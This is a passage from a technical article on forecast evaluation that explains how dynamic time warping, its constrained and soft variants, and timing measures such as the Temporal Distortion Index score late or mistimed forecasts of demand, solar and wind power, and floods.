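Maruthachalam proves a lower bound that explains this. The DTW cost is at least the cost of matching the two first steps plus the cost of matching the two last steps. A multi-step forecast starts close to the last observation, so the first matching cost is usually small, but the forecast is least certain at the last step. Speech recognition had the same difficulty. In *Considerations in Dynamic Time Warping Algorithms for Discrete Word Recognition*, Rabiner, Rosenberg and Levinson (1978) noted that the original algorithm assumed exact synchrony at both ends of a word, which was hard to achieve in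 practice.

Samara, Laperre and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamic Time Warping as a Means to Assess Solar Wind*, measured the edge effect on about four weeks of measured solar wind speed, the speed of the particles streaming from the Sun. Their forecast was a copy of the data shifted by one day. When they filled the gaps at the ends with constant values, the DTW cost was 0. When they filled the first day with the real measurements from the day before, the DTW cost was 5,242.86, all of it from the first and last day. This was only about 2% of the DTW cost of a flat line at the average speed, which was 253,850. In a window of eight steps, the edge effect can make up most of the DTW cost.

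They recommend cutting the series at quiet moments, so that no cut splits an event. An evaluator of day-ahead forecasts can join successive forecasts into one long series and cut it at quiet hours.

Another remedy is to drop the rule that the ends must match. *Dynamic Boundary Time Warping for Sub-sequence Matching with Few Examples* (2020) describes *sub-sequence DTW*, which matches the whole of one series to any part of the other. If the forecast may match any part of the outcome, the forecast that is three steps late has a DTW distance of 0. But so does the flat forecast, because all eight of its zeros can match the outcome's first step. Sub-sequence DTW is therefore a poor remedy for forecasts that may miss the event altogether.

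### Spurious matches

DTW can match one step to many, so it ignores how long an event lasts. Suppose demand peaks for four steps, (0,4,4,4,4,0,0,0), but the forecast peaks for only one, (0,0,0,4,0,0,0,0). DTW matches the forecast's single 4 to all four 4s in the outcome, and the cost is 0. The difference between a one-hour and a four-hour peak matters a great deal to a utility with a two-hour battery.

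Keogh and Pazzani, in *Derivative Dynamic Time Warping*, call a point that matches a large stretch of the other series a singularity. They attribute singularities to the way DTW warps time to account for differences in height. For example, suppose the outcome is (0,1,2,3,2,1,0,0) and the forecast is 1 too high at every step, (1,2,3,4,3,2,1,1). The timing is perfect and the sum of squared errors is 8. DTW reduces this sum to 4 by matching the outcome's rise with forecast values one step earlier and its fall with values one step later. Someone reading the path would conclude that the forecast event starts early and ends late.

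Random fluctuations in a forecast can also lower its DTW cost. As an extreme case, suppose the outcome alternates between 0 and 1 for 16 steps and the forecast does the opposite, so that it is wrong at every step. Its sum of squared errors is 16, against 4 for a constant forecast of 0.5. Shifted by one step, though, the alternating forecast matches the outcome except at the two ends, so its DTW cost is only 2, while that of the constant forecast is still 4.

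Keogh and Pazzani tested how much warping DTW finds where there is none. They compared pairs of related series recorded at the same time, such as readings from acceleration sensors on the same Space Shuttle flight, which differed in small details but not in timing. They measured warping as the number of extra pairs in the path relative to the length of the series, so 0 means no warping and values near 1 mean almost the most possible. DTW averaged 0.17 on the Shuttle data, 0.24 on exchange rates and 0.19 on brain recordings, although the correct values were close to 0.

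In a second test, they shifted part of a series by a known amount and checked whether DTW recovered the shift. It did so almost perfectly when the heights were unchanged, but adding a bump of 0.2 to series with a standard deviation of 1 made the average misalignment about 30 times as large. Real forecasts almost always contain some error in height, so a raw DTW path tends to overstate the timing error.

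Their remedy, derivative DTW, matches slopes instead of values. The slope at step i is the average of two estimates,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(q_i-q_{i-1})+\tfrac{1}{2}(q_{i+1}-q_{i-1})\right],$$

and the cost of a pair is the squared difference between the two slopes. In the example with the constant error in level, the slopes are identical, so the path stays on the diagonal. The false warping in the three datasets fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, and the added bump barely affected the recovered shift. On the other hand, derivative DTW gives a forecast no penalty for being too high throughout, so it needs a separate measure of level. Differences between neighbouring steps also amplify noise, and Keogh and Pazzani smooth noisy series first.

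Subtracting each series' mean is a simpler way to remove a constant offset, but it doesn't help when only one peak is too high. Samara and colleagues tried derivative and weighted variants on the solar wind, got ambiguous results and kept plain DTW. They smoothed the measurements with a 12-hour moving average because their model's output was smooth, and matching a smooth curve to a jagged one produces many singularities. They warn that too much smoothing removes real features.

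### Limiting how far the path can warp

The oldest and most common safeguard is the *Sakoe-Chiba band*, which allows a pair only if its two steps are at most w apart. When w is zero, the path stays on the diagonal and the result is the sum of squared errors. Widening the band never increases the sum, which falls until it reaches that of plain DTW. The band also reduces computation because the program skips the cells outside it. For a horizon of 720 steps and a w of 24, it fills in about 35,000 cells instead of 518,400.

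The band's weakness is that it leaves delays up to its width unpenalized and abruptly penalizes longer ones. In the eight-step example with w = 1, the forecast that is one step late still scores 0, but the one that is two steps late scores 20, which is worse than the flat forecast. Singularities can still form inside the band, though they are shorter.

Narrow bands work best for classification, where a program gives a series the label of the most similar known series. In *Everything you know about Dynamic Time Warping is Wrong*, Ratanamahatana and Keogh tested every width on seven datasets. Accuracy peaked at widths between 1% and 10% of the series length, and at 3% or less on five datasets. They argue that the customary 10% is a habit inherited from speech processing.

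A forecaster has no labels for tuning the band, but can base it on how far off an event's predicted time can be before the forecast stops being useful. If a battery operator can adapt to a peak that is up to an hour off, a one-hour band fits, which is four steps in 15-minute data. Samara and colleagues chose a two-day band because that was roughly the largest error in their model's arrival times. Even in the period when the model did best, some matched points were two days apart, the most the band allowed. When many matches reach the limit, the measured timing error depends partly on the chosen band.

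Sakoe and Chiba also introduced a *slope constraint*, which limits how many moves in a row the path can make to the right or down. In the version that worked best for them, the path must make a diagonal move before it can repeat a move to the right or down. One forecast step can then match at most two outcome steps, so the one-step peak could no longer match all four steps of the plateau. In their tests on spoken Japanese digits and place names, the resulting algorithm made at most about two-thirds as many errors as the best earlier method.

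*Weighted DTW* replaces the sudden cutoff with a gradual penalty. Jeong, Jeong and Omitaomu (2011), in *Weighted dynamic time warping for time series classification*, multiply the cost of each pair by a weight that grows with its distance from the diagonal. But as Herrmann and Webb (2021) point out in *Amercing*, a cost of zero stays zero whatever the weight, so the forecasts one and two steps late would both still have zero cost. When the match is imperfect, the penalty does take effect, but its size depends on the errors in height as well as on the delay, so the same delay is penalized less when the forecast has a better shape.

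Herrmann and Webb's variant, amerced DTW, adds a fixed penalty ω every time the path moves right or down instead of diagonally. A one-step delay needs one such move before the event and one after it, so it adds 2ω, and a two-step delay adds 4ω. Amerced DTW equals plain DTW when ω = 0 and the sum of squared errors when ω is very large.

So ω sets how heavily timing errors count relative to size errors. If a planner considers a peak one step late to be as bad as a peak of 3 instead of 4 at the right time, 2ω should equal the height error of 1, so ω should be 0.5. The penalty depends on the units of the series, so ω has to be reset for each dataset. The penalty applies only when the offset changes, so a whole day of forecasts that are one step late adds the same 2ω as one late peak.

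Longer paths add up more costs, so evaluators often divide the DTW cost by the number of pairs in the path, which ranges from k to 2k − 1. The normalised score is ambiguous when paths of different lengths tie for the lowest cost. For the flat forecast, paths of 8 and 15 pairs both cost 18, so the score is either 2.25 or 1.2 depending on how the program breaks ties. Sakoe and Chiba avoided this by counting diagonal moves twice, which makes the total weight 2k for every path. When all the forecasts have the same horizon, dividing by k is enough and leaves their ranking unchanged.

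### Edit distances that charge for warping

Spelling checkers compare two words by counting the letters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. *Time Warp Edit Distance* and *Move-Split-Merge* apply the same idea to time series. Both penalize shifting an event in time, so neither gives a late forecast a distance of zero.

*Time Warp Edit Distance* (Marteau, 2008) measures the distance between two series by adding up penalties for deleting and matching points. The penalty for deleting a point is a fixed gap penalty λ, plus the difference in value from the point before it, plus a stiffness ν times the time between them. The penalty for matching two points is the difference between their values, plus ν times the difference between their times, plus the same two terms for the points just before them. The penalty for a late event therefore grows with both its delay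 and its duration. Marteau proved that the distance is a metric whenever λ is at least zero and ν is above zero, so it is zero only between identical series, and the distance between two series is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

DTW can give a distance of 0 between two different series, and it can violate the triangle inequality. Maruthachalam shows both with a small example that uses absolute differences between matched values. The series (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) are at distance 0 from each other, but their distances from (0,0,0) are 1 and 2. If a forecast contains the plateau at 1, the plateau's length doesn't affect the distance, but if the forecast stays at 0, each step of the plateau adds 1.

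In Move-Split-Merge, a move changes a value and costs the size of the change. A split duplicates a value and a merge removes a duplicate. Each costs a constant c, plus an extra amount if the added or removed value does not lie between its neighbour and the value it is matched with. The forecast that is one step late needs one split and one merge, both of zeros, for a cost of 2c. *Soft-MSM* (Holder and Bagnall, 2026) contrasts this with DTW, which has no explicit cost for leaving the diagonal, and introduces a differentiable version of Move-Split-Merge for training.

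The table gives the distances for the eight-step example, with ω = 1 for amerced DTW, λ = 1 and ν = 0.1 for Time Warp Edit Distance, and c = 0.5 for Move-Split-Merge. For Time Warp Edit Distance, the first step of the forecast must be matched to the first step of the outcome, as in DTW. The last two columns use absolute instead of squared differences, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

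| Forecast | Squared error | DTW | DTW, band of 1 | Amerced DTW | Time Warp Edit Distance | Move-Split-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step late | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two steps late | 34 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Three steps late | 36 | 3 | 35 | 9 | 9.4 | 4 |
| On time, half height | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Flat | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

With these settings, the three measures with an additive penalty rank the late forecasts in order of delay, all ahead of the flat one. Where the half-height forecast falls among them depends on the settings. With a large enough warping penalty, the flat forecast would again rank ahead of the late ones.

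### Evidence from classification and clustering

Most comparisons of these measures come from classification and clustering, and they don't agree on which measure is best. *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* (2016) cites an earlier study of 72 classification problems that found no significant difference between DTW, weighted DTW, Time Warp Edit Distance and Move-Split-Merge. In clustering, which groups series without labels, *A Review and Evaluation of Elastic Distance Functions for Time Series Clustering* (2022) found that DTW was no better than ordinary pointwise distance, even after tuning, and that Move-Split-Merge was the best of nine measures.

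These results are only weak guidance for forecasting. A heartbeat recorded half a second late belongs to the same class, so a measure can ignore the delay without harm, and researchers tune the amount of warping to get the labels right. In forecasting, the right penalty for a delay depends on how the forecast will be used, and a benchmark of labelled series contains no information about that. Samara and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They compared a physical model of the solar wind with a flat line at the average speed. In two of their periods, the model had a higher squared error than the flat line but a lower DTW cost, and the plots showed that it had the right variations with a time lag. The DTW cost does not show whether a lag of that size is acceptable.

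## Scoring timing and size separately

Squared error mixes a forecast's delay with its errors in size, and the DTW cost leaves the delay out. Telling whether a forecast is late, too small or both takes at least two numbers, one in units of time and one in units of the series. Some measures of timing error don't need warping.

### The lag with the highest correlation

To measure a constant delay, the evaluator can slide the forecast along the outcome, compute the correlation at each offset and take the offset with the highest correlation. If a positive lag means that the forecast is late, this is

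$$\ell^*=\arg\max_\ell\ \text{corr}(\hat y_{t+\ell},\,y_t).$$

In the eight-step example, the outcome is (0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0). For the forecast that is one step late, the sum of products with the outcome is 8 at offset 0, 18 at offset 1 and 8 at offset 2. The sum is largest at offset 1, so the lag is 1. A forecast that is also one step late but half as high has half these sums and the same lag. To measure the size error, the evaluator slides the forecast back by the lag and compares its heights with the outcome's, as Hoffman did with weather maps.

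A single lag can mislead when the delay varies. Suppose demand has a one-hour morning peak of 3 units and a one-hour evening peak of 4, and the forecast puts the morning peak on time and the evening peak two hours late. The sum of products is 9 at lag 0 and 16 at lag 2, so the measured lag is two hours, which is wrong for the morning peak. If the morning peak were larger, the measured lag would be zero.

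Slow cycles also make the lag hard to locate. Two daily sine waves an hour apart still have a correlation of 0.97, so a little noise can move the peak correlation by an hour. In electricity demand, much of the daily cycle follows the clock, and almost any forecast gets that part right, which can hide a weather-driven change that the forecast predicts late. Subtracting the usual daily profile from both series first reduces this problem.

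The lag works best when the delay is constant. For rolling forecasts, it is best to compute the lag separately for each lead time.

### The error in the peak hour

For daily load, the user often cares about one event, so the simplest timing score is the distance between the forecast's highest hour and the real one:

$$e=\left|\arg\max_h \hat y_h-\arg\max_h y_h\right|.$$

Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, used this score on a neural network that forecast Panama's electricity demand for each day of January 2019. The network put the peak in the right hour on 16 of 31 days, and its median error was zero hours. A weekly seasonal-naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier, had the same two scores, even though the network received the actual weather for the day ahead, which no real forecaster has.

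Akamatsu and Yamanaka mainly asked whether the network's attention weights explain its peak timing. These weights determine how much the network draws on the weather and calendar inputs for each future hour. The hour with the largest weight was a median of 5 hours from the real peak and never coincided with it. Evaluators should therefore measure timing on the forecast itself rather than infer it from attention maps.

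Their results also show how coarse the median is. A model that is exactly right on more than half the days has a median error of zero, even if it is ten hours off on all the others. The mean error and the share of days within one hour are more informative. A month is also a short test. When Akamatsu and Yamanaka trained the network three times from different random starting points, it got the exact hour right on 16, 16 and 20 of the same 30 days, so a four-day difference between two models could be due to chance in training.

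The peak hour is unstable when a day has two peaks of similar height. If demand reaches 100 at 11:00 and 99 at 19:00, and the forecast predicts 99 and 100 for those hours, the peak-hour error is eight hours, although the forecast is nearly perfect. An evaluator can check for this by looking up the actual demand at the hour of the forecast peak. Here it is 99% of the true maximum, so a utility that acted on the forecast would have lost little.

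The peak-hour error does not depend on the height of the peak. In the eight-step example, the averaged forecast has a hump only half as high as the real peak, but its maximum is at step 4, so its peak-hour error is zero if the event arrives on time. The evaluator therefore has to report the error in peak height as well.

### Amplitude, frequency and phase errors

Some series, such as heartbeats and the vibrations of rotating machines, have a cycle instead of a single event. For such series, Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSynth*, measured amplitude error with MAE and MSE, and frequency error as the difference between the strongest frequencies in the forecast and the outcome. They measured phase error as the average difference between the two series' positions within the cycle.

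They used the Hilbert transform to find the position within the cycle at each step. The transform shifts each frequency component of a series by a quarter of that component's period. The original and shifted values are the coordinates of an arrow that turns once per cycle, and the arrow's angle is the phase.

They generated artificial signals whose parameters came from real recordings of pulse and heart activity, then trained twelve models to predict 100 steps from the previous 50. The table shows some of the results on noise-free signals, averaged over three kinds of signal. The phase errors appear to be in degrees.

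| Model | Type | Mean MAE | Mean phase error | Median phase error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICN-Mean | Convolutional | 0.011 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 0.027 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| N-BEATS | Multilayer perceptron | 0.028 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| MICN-Regre | Convolutional | 0.030 | 24.9 | 7.0 |
| DLinear | Linear | 0.079 | 54.4 | 50.6 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.081 | 55.0 | 50.1 |

PatchTST, N-BEATS and MICN-Regre have almost the same average MAE, but the mean phase errors of N-BEATS and MICN-Regre are more than three times as large as PatchTST's. The median phase errors of all three are close together, so the gap in the means comes from a minority of signals on which N-BEATS and MICN-Regre got the cycle's timing badly wrong.

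The linear models did worse on every measure because their forecasts collapsed to a simple oscillation or, at times, to the average value. Haque and colleagues then tested the models on frequencies outside the training range. The linear models' phase errors hardly changed, but these models had not tracked the phase in the first place. The nonlinear models' forecasts responded to the new frequencies but were sometimes badly wrong. A phase error that stays constant when conditions change is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is also small.

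MAE and MSE don't fully separate amplitude errors from phase errors, because they also rise when a forecast is late. A sine wave of the right height that is 10 degrees late has an MAE of 0.11 times its amplitude. The ratio of the forecast and actual amplitudes is a cleaner measure of size, and the length of the turning arrow gives each amplitude.

The phase error should account for angles wrapping around, so that the difference between 359 degrees and 1 degree counts as 2 degrees, not 358. Phase is meaningless where a series is nearly flat, because noise then determines the arrow's direction. The measure suits series with one dominant cycle and a mean near zero, and is a poor choice for a wind ramp or a single flood.

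### The Temporal Distortion Index

When the delay varies and the series has no regular cycle, the evaluator needs the warping path. The Temporal Distortion Index (TDI), which Frías-Paredes and colleagues developed for wind power, summarises the path as the area between it and the diagonal of the cost matrix, divided by the total area on one side of the diagonal. The index is 0 for a path on the diagonal and 1 for a path that runs along the edges of the matrix.

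In the eight-step example, the path runs from (1,1) to (8,8), so the area on one side of the diagonal is half of 7×7, or 24.5. For the forecast that is one step late, the area between the diagonal and the path marked in the previous section's cost matrix is 5.5, so the TDI is 5.5/24.5, or 22%.

Machine-learning papers usually replace the area with a sum over the matched pairs. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) presents this version as an approximation of the area, computed by weighting each cell on the path with a penalty. Le Guen and Thome use the squared distance from the diagonal:

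$$\text{TDI}=\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{path}}(i-j)^2.$$

Both versions depend on which path the program returns. For the forecast one step late, every path with a DTW cost of zero contains the pairs (3,4), (4,5) and (5,6), which match the event and add 3 to the sum. Depending on the path, the zeros before the event add between 1 and 6, and so do the zeros after it, so the TDI can range from 5/64 to 15/64. The table gives the range for four forecasts.

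| Forecast | TDI, squared sum | TDI, area |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 10% |
| One step late | 0.08 to 0.23 | 18% to 31% |
| Two steps late | 0.34 to 0.55 | 41% to 51% |
| Flat | 0 to 3.6 | 0 to 100% |

With the squared sum, a perfect forecast can get a higher distortion than a late one, depending on which of the tied paths is chosen. The index is meaningless for the flat forecast, which has no event to match, because a program that breaks ties in favor of diagonal moves returns 0 and another may return the maximum. Exact ties are rare in measured data, but on a windless night or under a clear sky, the paths differ so little in cost that noise determines which one is chosen.

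A report of TDI should therefore state the tie-breaking rule. Preferring diagonal moves is a sensible default, and a small fixed penalty on each non-diagonal move, as in amerced DTW, has a similar effect. With that penalty, the perfect forecast always scores 0, and the range for the forecast one step late narrows from 5/64–15/64 to 5/64–7/64. Another option is averaging the offset $j-i$ only over pairs in which the outcome is above some threshold. In the eight-step example, this average is exactly 1 for the forecast one step late and 2 for the forecast two steps late, whichever optimal path the program returns.

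The two versions also scale differently. If a forecast is late by d steps throughout a long horizon of k steps, the area version is about 2d/k and the squared sum is about d²/k. For a day-ahead forecast that is an hour late, the area version is about 8% in both hourly and 15-minute data, but the squared sum is 0.04 in hourly data and 0.17 in 15-minute data. Squared-sum values are comparable only between forecasts with the same horizon and time step.

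### Telling early from late

The TDI has no sign, so a forecast that is an hour early can have the same score as one that is an hour late. The warping path still contains the direction, since in the cost matrix it lies to the right of the diagonal where the forecast is late and to the left where it is early. Vallance and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a standardized procedure to assess solar forecast accuracy*, measured the two areas separately and combined them into the Temporal Distortion Mix (TDM):

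$$\text{TDM}=2\,\frac{\text{TDI}_{\text{late}}}{\text{TDI}}-1.$$

The TDM is 1 when all the distortion is late, −1 when all of it is early and 0 when the two balance. A forecast with 6% late and 2% early distortion has a TDM of 0.5, but so does one with 0.6% and 0.2%, so the TDM is useful only alongside the TDI, which measures the total distortion.

*Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images* (Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby, 2021) applied both scores to forecasts of sunlight reaching the ground near Paris ten minutes ahead. Four kinds of neural network made the forecasts from photographs of the sky and recent measurements. The benchmark was smart persistence, which assumes that clouds will keep blocking the same share of the sunlight and adjusts only for the sun's movement. The first four columns of numbers in the table are from the study, for networks trained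 on MSE. The last two use the TDM to split the TDI into its late and early parts, and are approximate because they come from averages over 100 sequences.

| Forecast | Gain in RMSE over smart persistence | Ramp score | TDI | TDM | Late part | Early part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | 0% | 28.9 | 7.8% | 0.79 | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| CNN | 18.1% | 20.2 | 10.5% | 0.34 | 7.0% | 3.5% |
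| CNN+LSTM | 19.2% | 20.2 | 10.0% | 0.34 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 3D-CNN | 19.7% | 19.6 | 9.4% | 0.49 | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| ConvLSTM | 20.4% | 20.2 | 9.8% | 0.64 | 8.0% | 1.8% |

All four networks had a clearly lower squared error than smart persistence, but their late distortion was about the same or larger. Their TDM was lower because they had more early distortion, not because they were less late, and the extra early distortion may be an artefact of matching a smooth forecast to a jagged series. On one day plotted in the paper, all the networks placed a peak ten minutes too late, as smart persistence did. Paletta and colleagues concluded that the networks behaved like a "very smart persistence" model that avoids the largest errors by forecasting intermediate values.

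The smart persistence forecast can also be used to check the index, because it is nearly a copy of the outcome delayed by ten minutes. In sequences of 100 measurements two minutes apart, a path that was ten minutes late throughout would have a TDI of 9.8%, but smart persistence scored 7.8%. The lower score is consistent with the path returning to the diagonal during steady weather, when there is no event to match.

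Paletta and colleagues rescaled the forecast and the outcome separately before warping them, so that differences in height would not produce false distortion. Because rescaling also removes some of the height error, the timing score must be paired with a separate size score.

*ECLIPSE* (2021), which forecasts solar energy from sky images, also splits the TDI into early and late parts. The split is worth reporting whenever early and late errors have different consequences. For example, releasing water from a reservoir a few hours too early usually causes a smaller problem than releasing it too late.

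### How much error a given shift removes

A TDI comes from the path with the lowest DTW cost, and that path may distort time a great deal for a tiny improvement in fit. *Assessing energy forecasting inaccuracy by simultaneously considering temporal and absolute errors* (Frías-Paredes, Mallor-Giménez and colleagues, 2017) therefore considers a range of alignments. It introduces a family of step patterns, which are the moves that a warping path may make, to let the analyst control how much distortion the alignment may use. For each amount of distortion, these patterns find the alignment with the lowest MAE between the transformed forecast and the real energy series. Plotting that MAE against the distortion gives a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, for each forecast. The paper demonstrates the method on real wind forecasts.

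The table shows a simplified version of such a curve for the eight-step example. For each maximum offset between matched steps (0, 1 or 2), it gives the lowest total absolute difference, divided by eight. When the maximum is 0, this is the ordinary MAE.

| Forecast | No offset | Up to 1 step | Up to 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step late | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps late | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two steps late, half height | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
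| On time, half height | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Flat | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the error in a row doesn't change, it is all size error, because no shift in time reduces it. In the third row, the error falls until the offset reaches two steps, which is the forecast's delay, and the 0.375 that remains is size error. The flat forecast beats the forecast that is one step late if the user can't tolerate any delay, but loses to it if the user can tolerate one step. When two curves cross like this, the better forecast depends on how much delay the user can tolerate.

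*Dynamic mean absolute error* (Frías-Paredes, Mallor-Giménez and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, combines temporal and absolute error in a single index, again with wind forecasts as examples. A single index makes it easy to rank models, but it fixes how many megawatts of error count as much as a minute of timing error. The full curve leaves that choice to the user. *The Temporal Distortion Index (TDI)* (Gastón, Frías-Paredes and colleagues, 2017) applied the two-sided comparison to solar radiation and suggested using it to guide the combination of forecasting models. One model's good timing could then complement another's good estimate of size.

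### Ramps and change points

For wind and solar power, the steepness of a change can matter as much as its size. The ramp score of Vallance and colleagues measures errors in steepness. It first reduces the forecast and the observations to straight segments with the swinging-door algorithm, which extends a segment until a point falls too far from the current trend and then starts a new one. For solar data, Paletta and colleagues set the tolerance for this distance at 5% of the day's maximum sunlight under a clear sky. The ramp score is the absolute difference between the slopes of the two simplified series, averaged over time.

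The ramp score compares slopes at the same moment, so it also penalizes a mistimed ramp twice. In the eight-step example, with a tolerance small enough to keep every change of slope, the forecast that is one step late has a ramp score of 1.71, worse than the flat forecast's 1.14. This helps to explain why the networks' ramp scores in the solar results were 25% to 32% better than that of smart persistence, although their forecasts were no less late. The score penalizes a smoothed ramp less than a full-size ramp in the wrong place. It is most useful for comparing the steepness of forecasts with similar timing errors.

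The Hausdorff distance measures only timing. An algorithm first finds the change points in each series, which are the moments when its level or trend shifts. If A is the set of change points in the outcome and B the set in the forecast, the distance is

$$H=\max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}|a-b|,\ \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}|a-b|\Big\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any change point and its nearest counterpart in the other series. Suppose the outcome changes at steps 20, 50 and 80. A forecast with changes at 22, 49 and 80 has a distance of 2. If it misses the last change, the distance is 31, and if it has all three but adds a false one at step 65, the distance is 15. A single miss or false alarm can therefore determine the distance, however well the other changes are timed. The evaluator can instead count misses and false alarms separately and average the timing error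 over the matched changes.

Change points suit series that switch between clear states, such as a machine that turns on and off or a wind farm that shuts down in a storm. In smooth series, the positions of change points depend heavily on the detection algorithm's settings, so the forecast and the observed series need the same settings. Le Guen and Thome used the Hausdorff distance and the ramp score to evaluate networks they had trained with other measures of timing and shape.

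### Household load

The electricity use of a single home consists of short spikes from appliances such as kettles and ovens, on a low base. A forecaster may know that the oven usually runs in the evening but not in which half-hour. Haben and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption*, proposed a score that lets the evaluator reorder the forecast values, moving each by at most w steps, before comparing them with the outcome:

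$$E=\min_{P}\Big(\sum_t\big|(P\hat y)_t-y_t\big|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where P is any permitted reordering. They set p to 4, so that errors on large spikes dominate. Finding the best reordering is an assignment problem, like giving each of k workers a different job at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.

Unlike DTW, this score uses each forecast value exactly once, so it accounts for how long an event lasts. In the previous section's example, DTW matched a one-step peak to a four-step plateau with a distance of 0. Reordering leaves three of the plateau's four steps unmatched, however large w is, and doesn't change the forecast's total energy.

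The score works less well for wide events. When w is 1, values can only swap between neighbouring steps, so a single-step spike that is one step late has an error of 0. For the three-step event in the eight-step example, the best swap puts the peak in the right place but leaves the edges wrong, and the sum of squared errors falls from 20 to 2. To remove the error completely, w has to be 3, because a zero in front of the forecast event must move three steps to get behind it.

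The score doesn't depend on order within the window, so a forecast with the kettle before the oven scores the same as one with the oven first. That hardly matters for a household, but for a river or a wind farm it matters whether a rise comes before or after a fall. The right window depends on how the forecast will be used. For example, a w of 1 is reasonable for half-hourly data if a home battery can wait half an hour for a spike.

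### River floods

A flood has a rise, a crest and a fall, and hydrologists usually know which simulated flood corresponds to which real one. *Series distance* (Ehret and Zehe, 2011) therefore compares the two series flood by flood. It first identifies the events in both series and counts hits, misses and false alarms. For each matched flood, it pairs the real rising limb with the simulated one, does the same for the falling limbs, and compares points at the same relative position along each pair. Each comparison gives one error in time and one in flow.

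Suppose a river's real flow rises steadily from 10 to 50 cubic metres per second between hours 6 and 12, and its simulated flow rises steadily from 12 to 42 between hours 8 and 13. The simulated rise starts 2 hours late and 2 cubic metres per second too high. Halfway up, the simulation is 1.5 hours late and 3 too low, and at the crest it is 1 hour late and 8 too low. A pointwise comparison at hour 9 would instead show a 40% underestimate, because the simulated flow is 18 and the real flow is 30.

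Pairing limbs also prevents the false matches that DTW can make between a rise and a fall, and it keeps long quiet periods from influencing the timing score. But the analyst has to define what counts as an event and how to merge small bumps on a rising limb, and those choices can change the result when the series is noisy or the forecast splits one flood into two. The method suits rivers with distinct floods and is hard to apply to wind power, where one ramp often runs into the next.

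## Soft-DTW: an alignment cost that a network can be trained on

Plain DTW can rank forecasts, but it is a poor loss for training a network. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each forecast value rose slightly (the gradient), then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. With DTW, this gradient depends only on the optimal warping path and jumps whenever a different path becomes optimal.

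Suppose demand steps up from 0 to 4, so that the outcome is (0,0,4,4), and the network forecasts (0,x,4,4). DTW matches x to either a 0 or a 4, so its cost is the smaller of x² and (4−x)². When x is 1.9, the gradient is +3.8, and training pushes x down to 0, the correct value. When x is 2.1, the gradient is −3.8, and training pushes x up to 4. The forecast then rises one step early, but its DTW cost is also 0. A small difference in the starting value of x therefore determines whether the trained forecast rises on time or one step early.

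Cuturi and Blondel (2017) argue that such jumps are likely to hamper gradient descent. Their loss, soft-DTW, takes every warping path into account and gives more weight to those with a lower alignment cost.

### A smooth minimum over all paths

Soft-DTW replaces the ordinary minimum with a smooth one:

$$\min{}^{\gamma}\{a_1,\dots,a_n\}=-\gamma\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-a_i/\gamma}.$$

The smoothing strength γ sets how much the larger numbers affect the smooth minimum. For the numbers 0, 1 and 1, the smooth minimum is −0.00001 when γ is 0.1 and −0.55 when γ is 1. The smooth minimum is always below the ordinary minimum because every extra term makes the sum larger.

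Soft-DTW is the smooth minimum of the costs of all possible paths. A horizon of 96 steps has more than 10⁷¹ paths, but a program can still compute soft-DTW by changing one operation in the DTW recursion:

$$R(i,j)=(y_i-\hat y_j)^2+\min{}^{\gamma}\{a_1,a_2,a_3\}.$$

Here $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the values of R in the three neighbouring cells from which a path can arrive.

We can see why this covers every path by giving each path the weight $e^{-\text{cost}/\gamma}$, which is the product of the weights of its cells. Then $e^{-R(i,j)/\gamma}$ is the total weight of all paths that reach cell (i,j). It equals the cell's own weight times the sum of the totals in the three neighbouring cells. The bottom right cell therefore gives the total weight Z of all complete paths, and soft-DTW is $-\gamma\log Z$. As γ approaches 0, the lowest-cost path dominates Z and soft-DTW approaches plain DTW.

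### The gradient as an average over paths

Dividing each path's weight by Z turns the weights into probabilities. Let $E(i,j)$ be the probability that a path drawn at random in this way passes through cell (i,j), and so matches outcome step i with forecast step j. The gradient for forecast step j is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{soft-DTW}}{\partial \hat y_j}=2\sum_{i=1}^{k}E(i,j)\,(\hat y_j-y_i).$$

Each outcome value pulls the forecast value towards itself in proportion to the probability that the two match. These probabilities change smoothly with the forecast, so the gradient does too. In the example with the unknown x, plain DTW's gradient jumps from +4 to −4 at x = 2, while the soft-DTW gradient with γ = 1 is about 0.8 there.

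The program finds the probabilities by going through the table backwards. It starts with a probability of 1 in the bottom right corner, where every path ends. It then divides each cell's probability among the three neighbours from which a path could have arrived, in proportion to their values of $e^{-R/\gamma}$. This takes one pass over the k² cells. Cuturi and Blondel also derived a forward recursion for the same average, but the computation it needs grows with k⁴ instead of k².

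### A first test on forecasting

Cuturi and Blondel tested the loss on 79 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series. A small network with one hidden layer received the first 60% of each series and predicted the rest. For each dataset, they trained the network once with an ordinary pointwise (Euclidean) loss and once with soft-DTW at each of four values of γ, then ranked the five resulting networks on test data. The table shows average ranks on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A warm start means that soft-DTW training began from the network already trained with the pointwise loss.

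| Training loss | Rank by DTW, random start | Rank by DTW, warm start | Rank by pointwise error, random start | Rank by pointwise error, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 3.46 | 4.21 | 1.05 | 1.70 |
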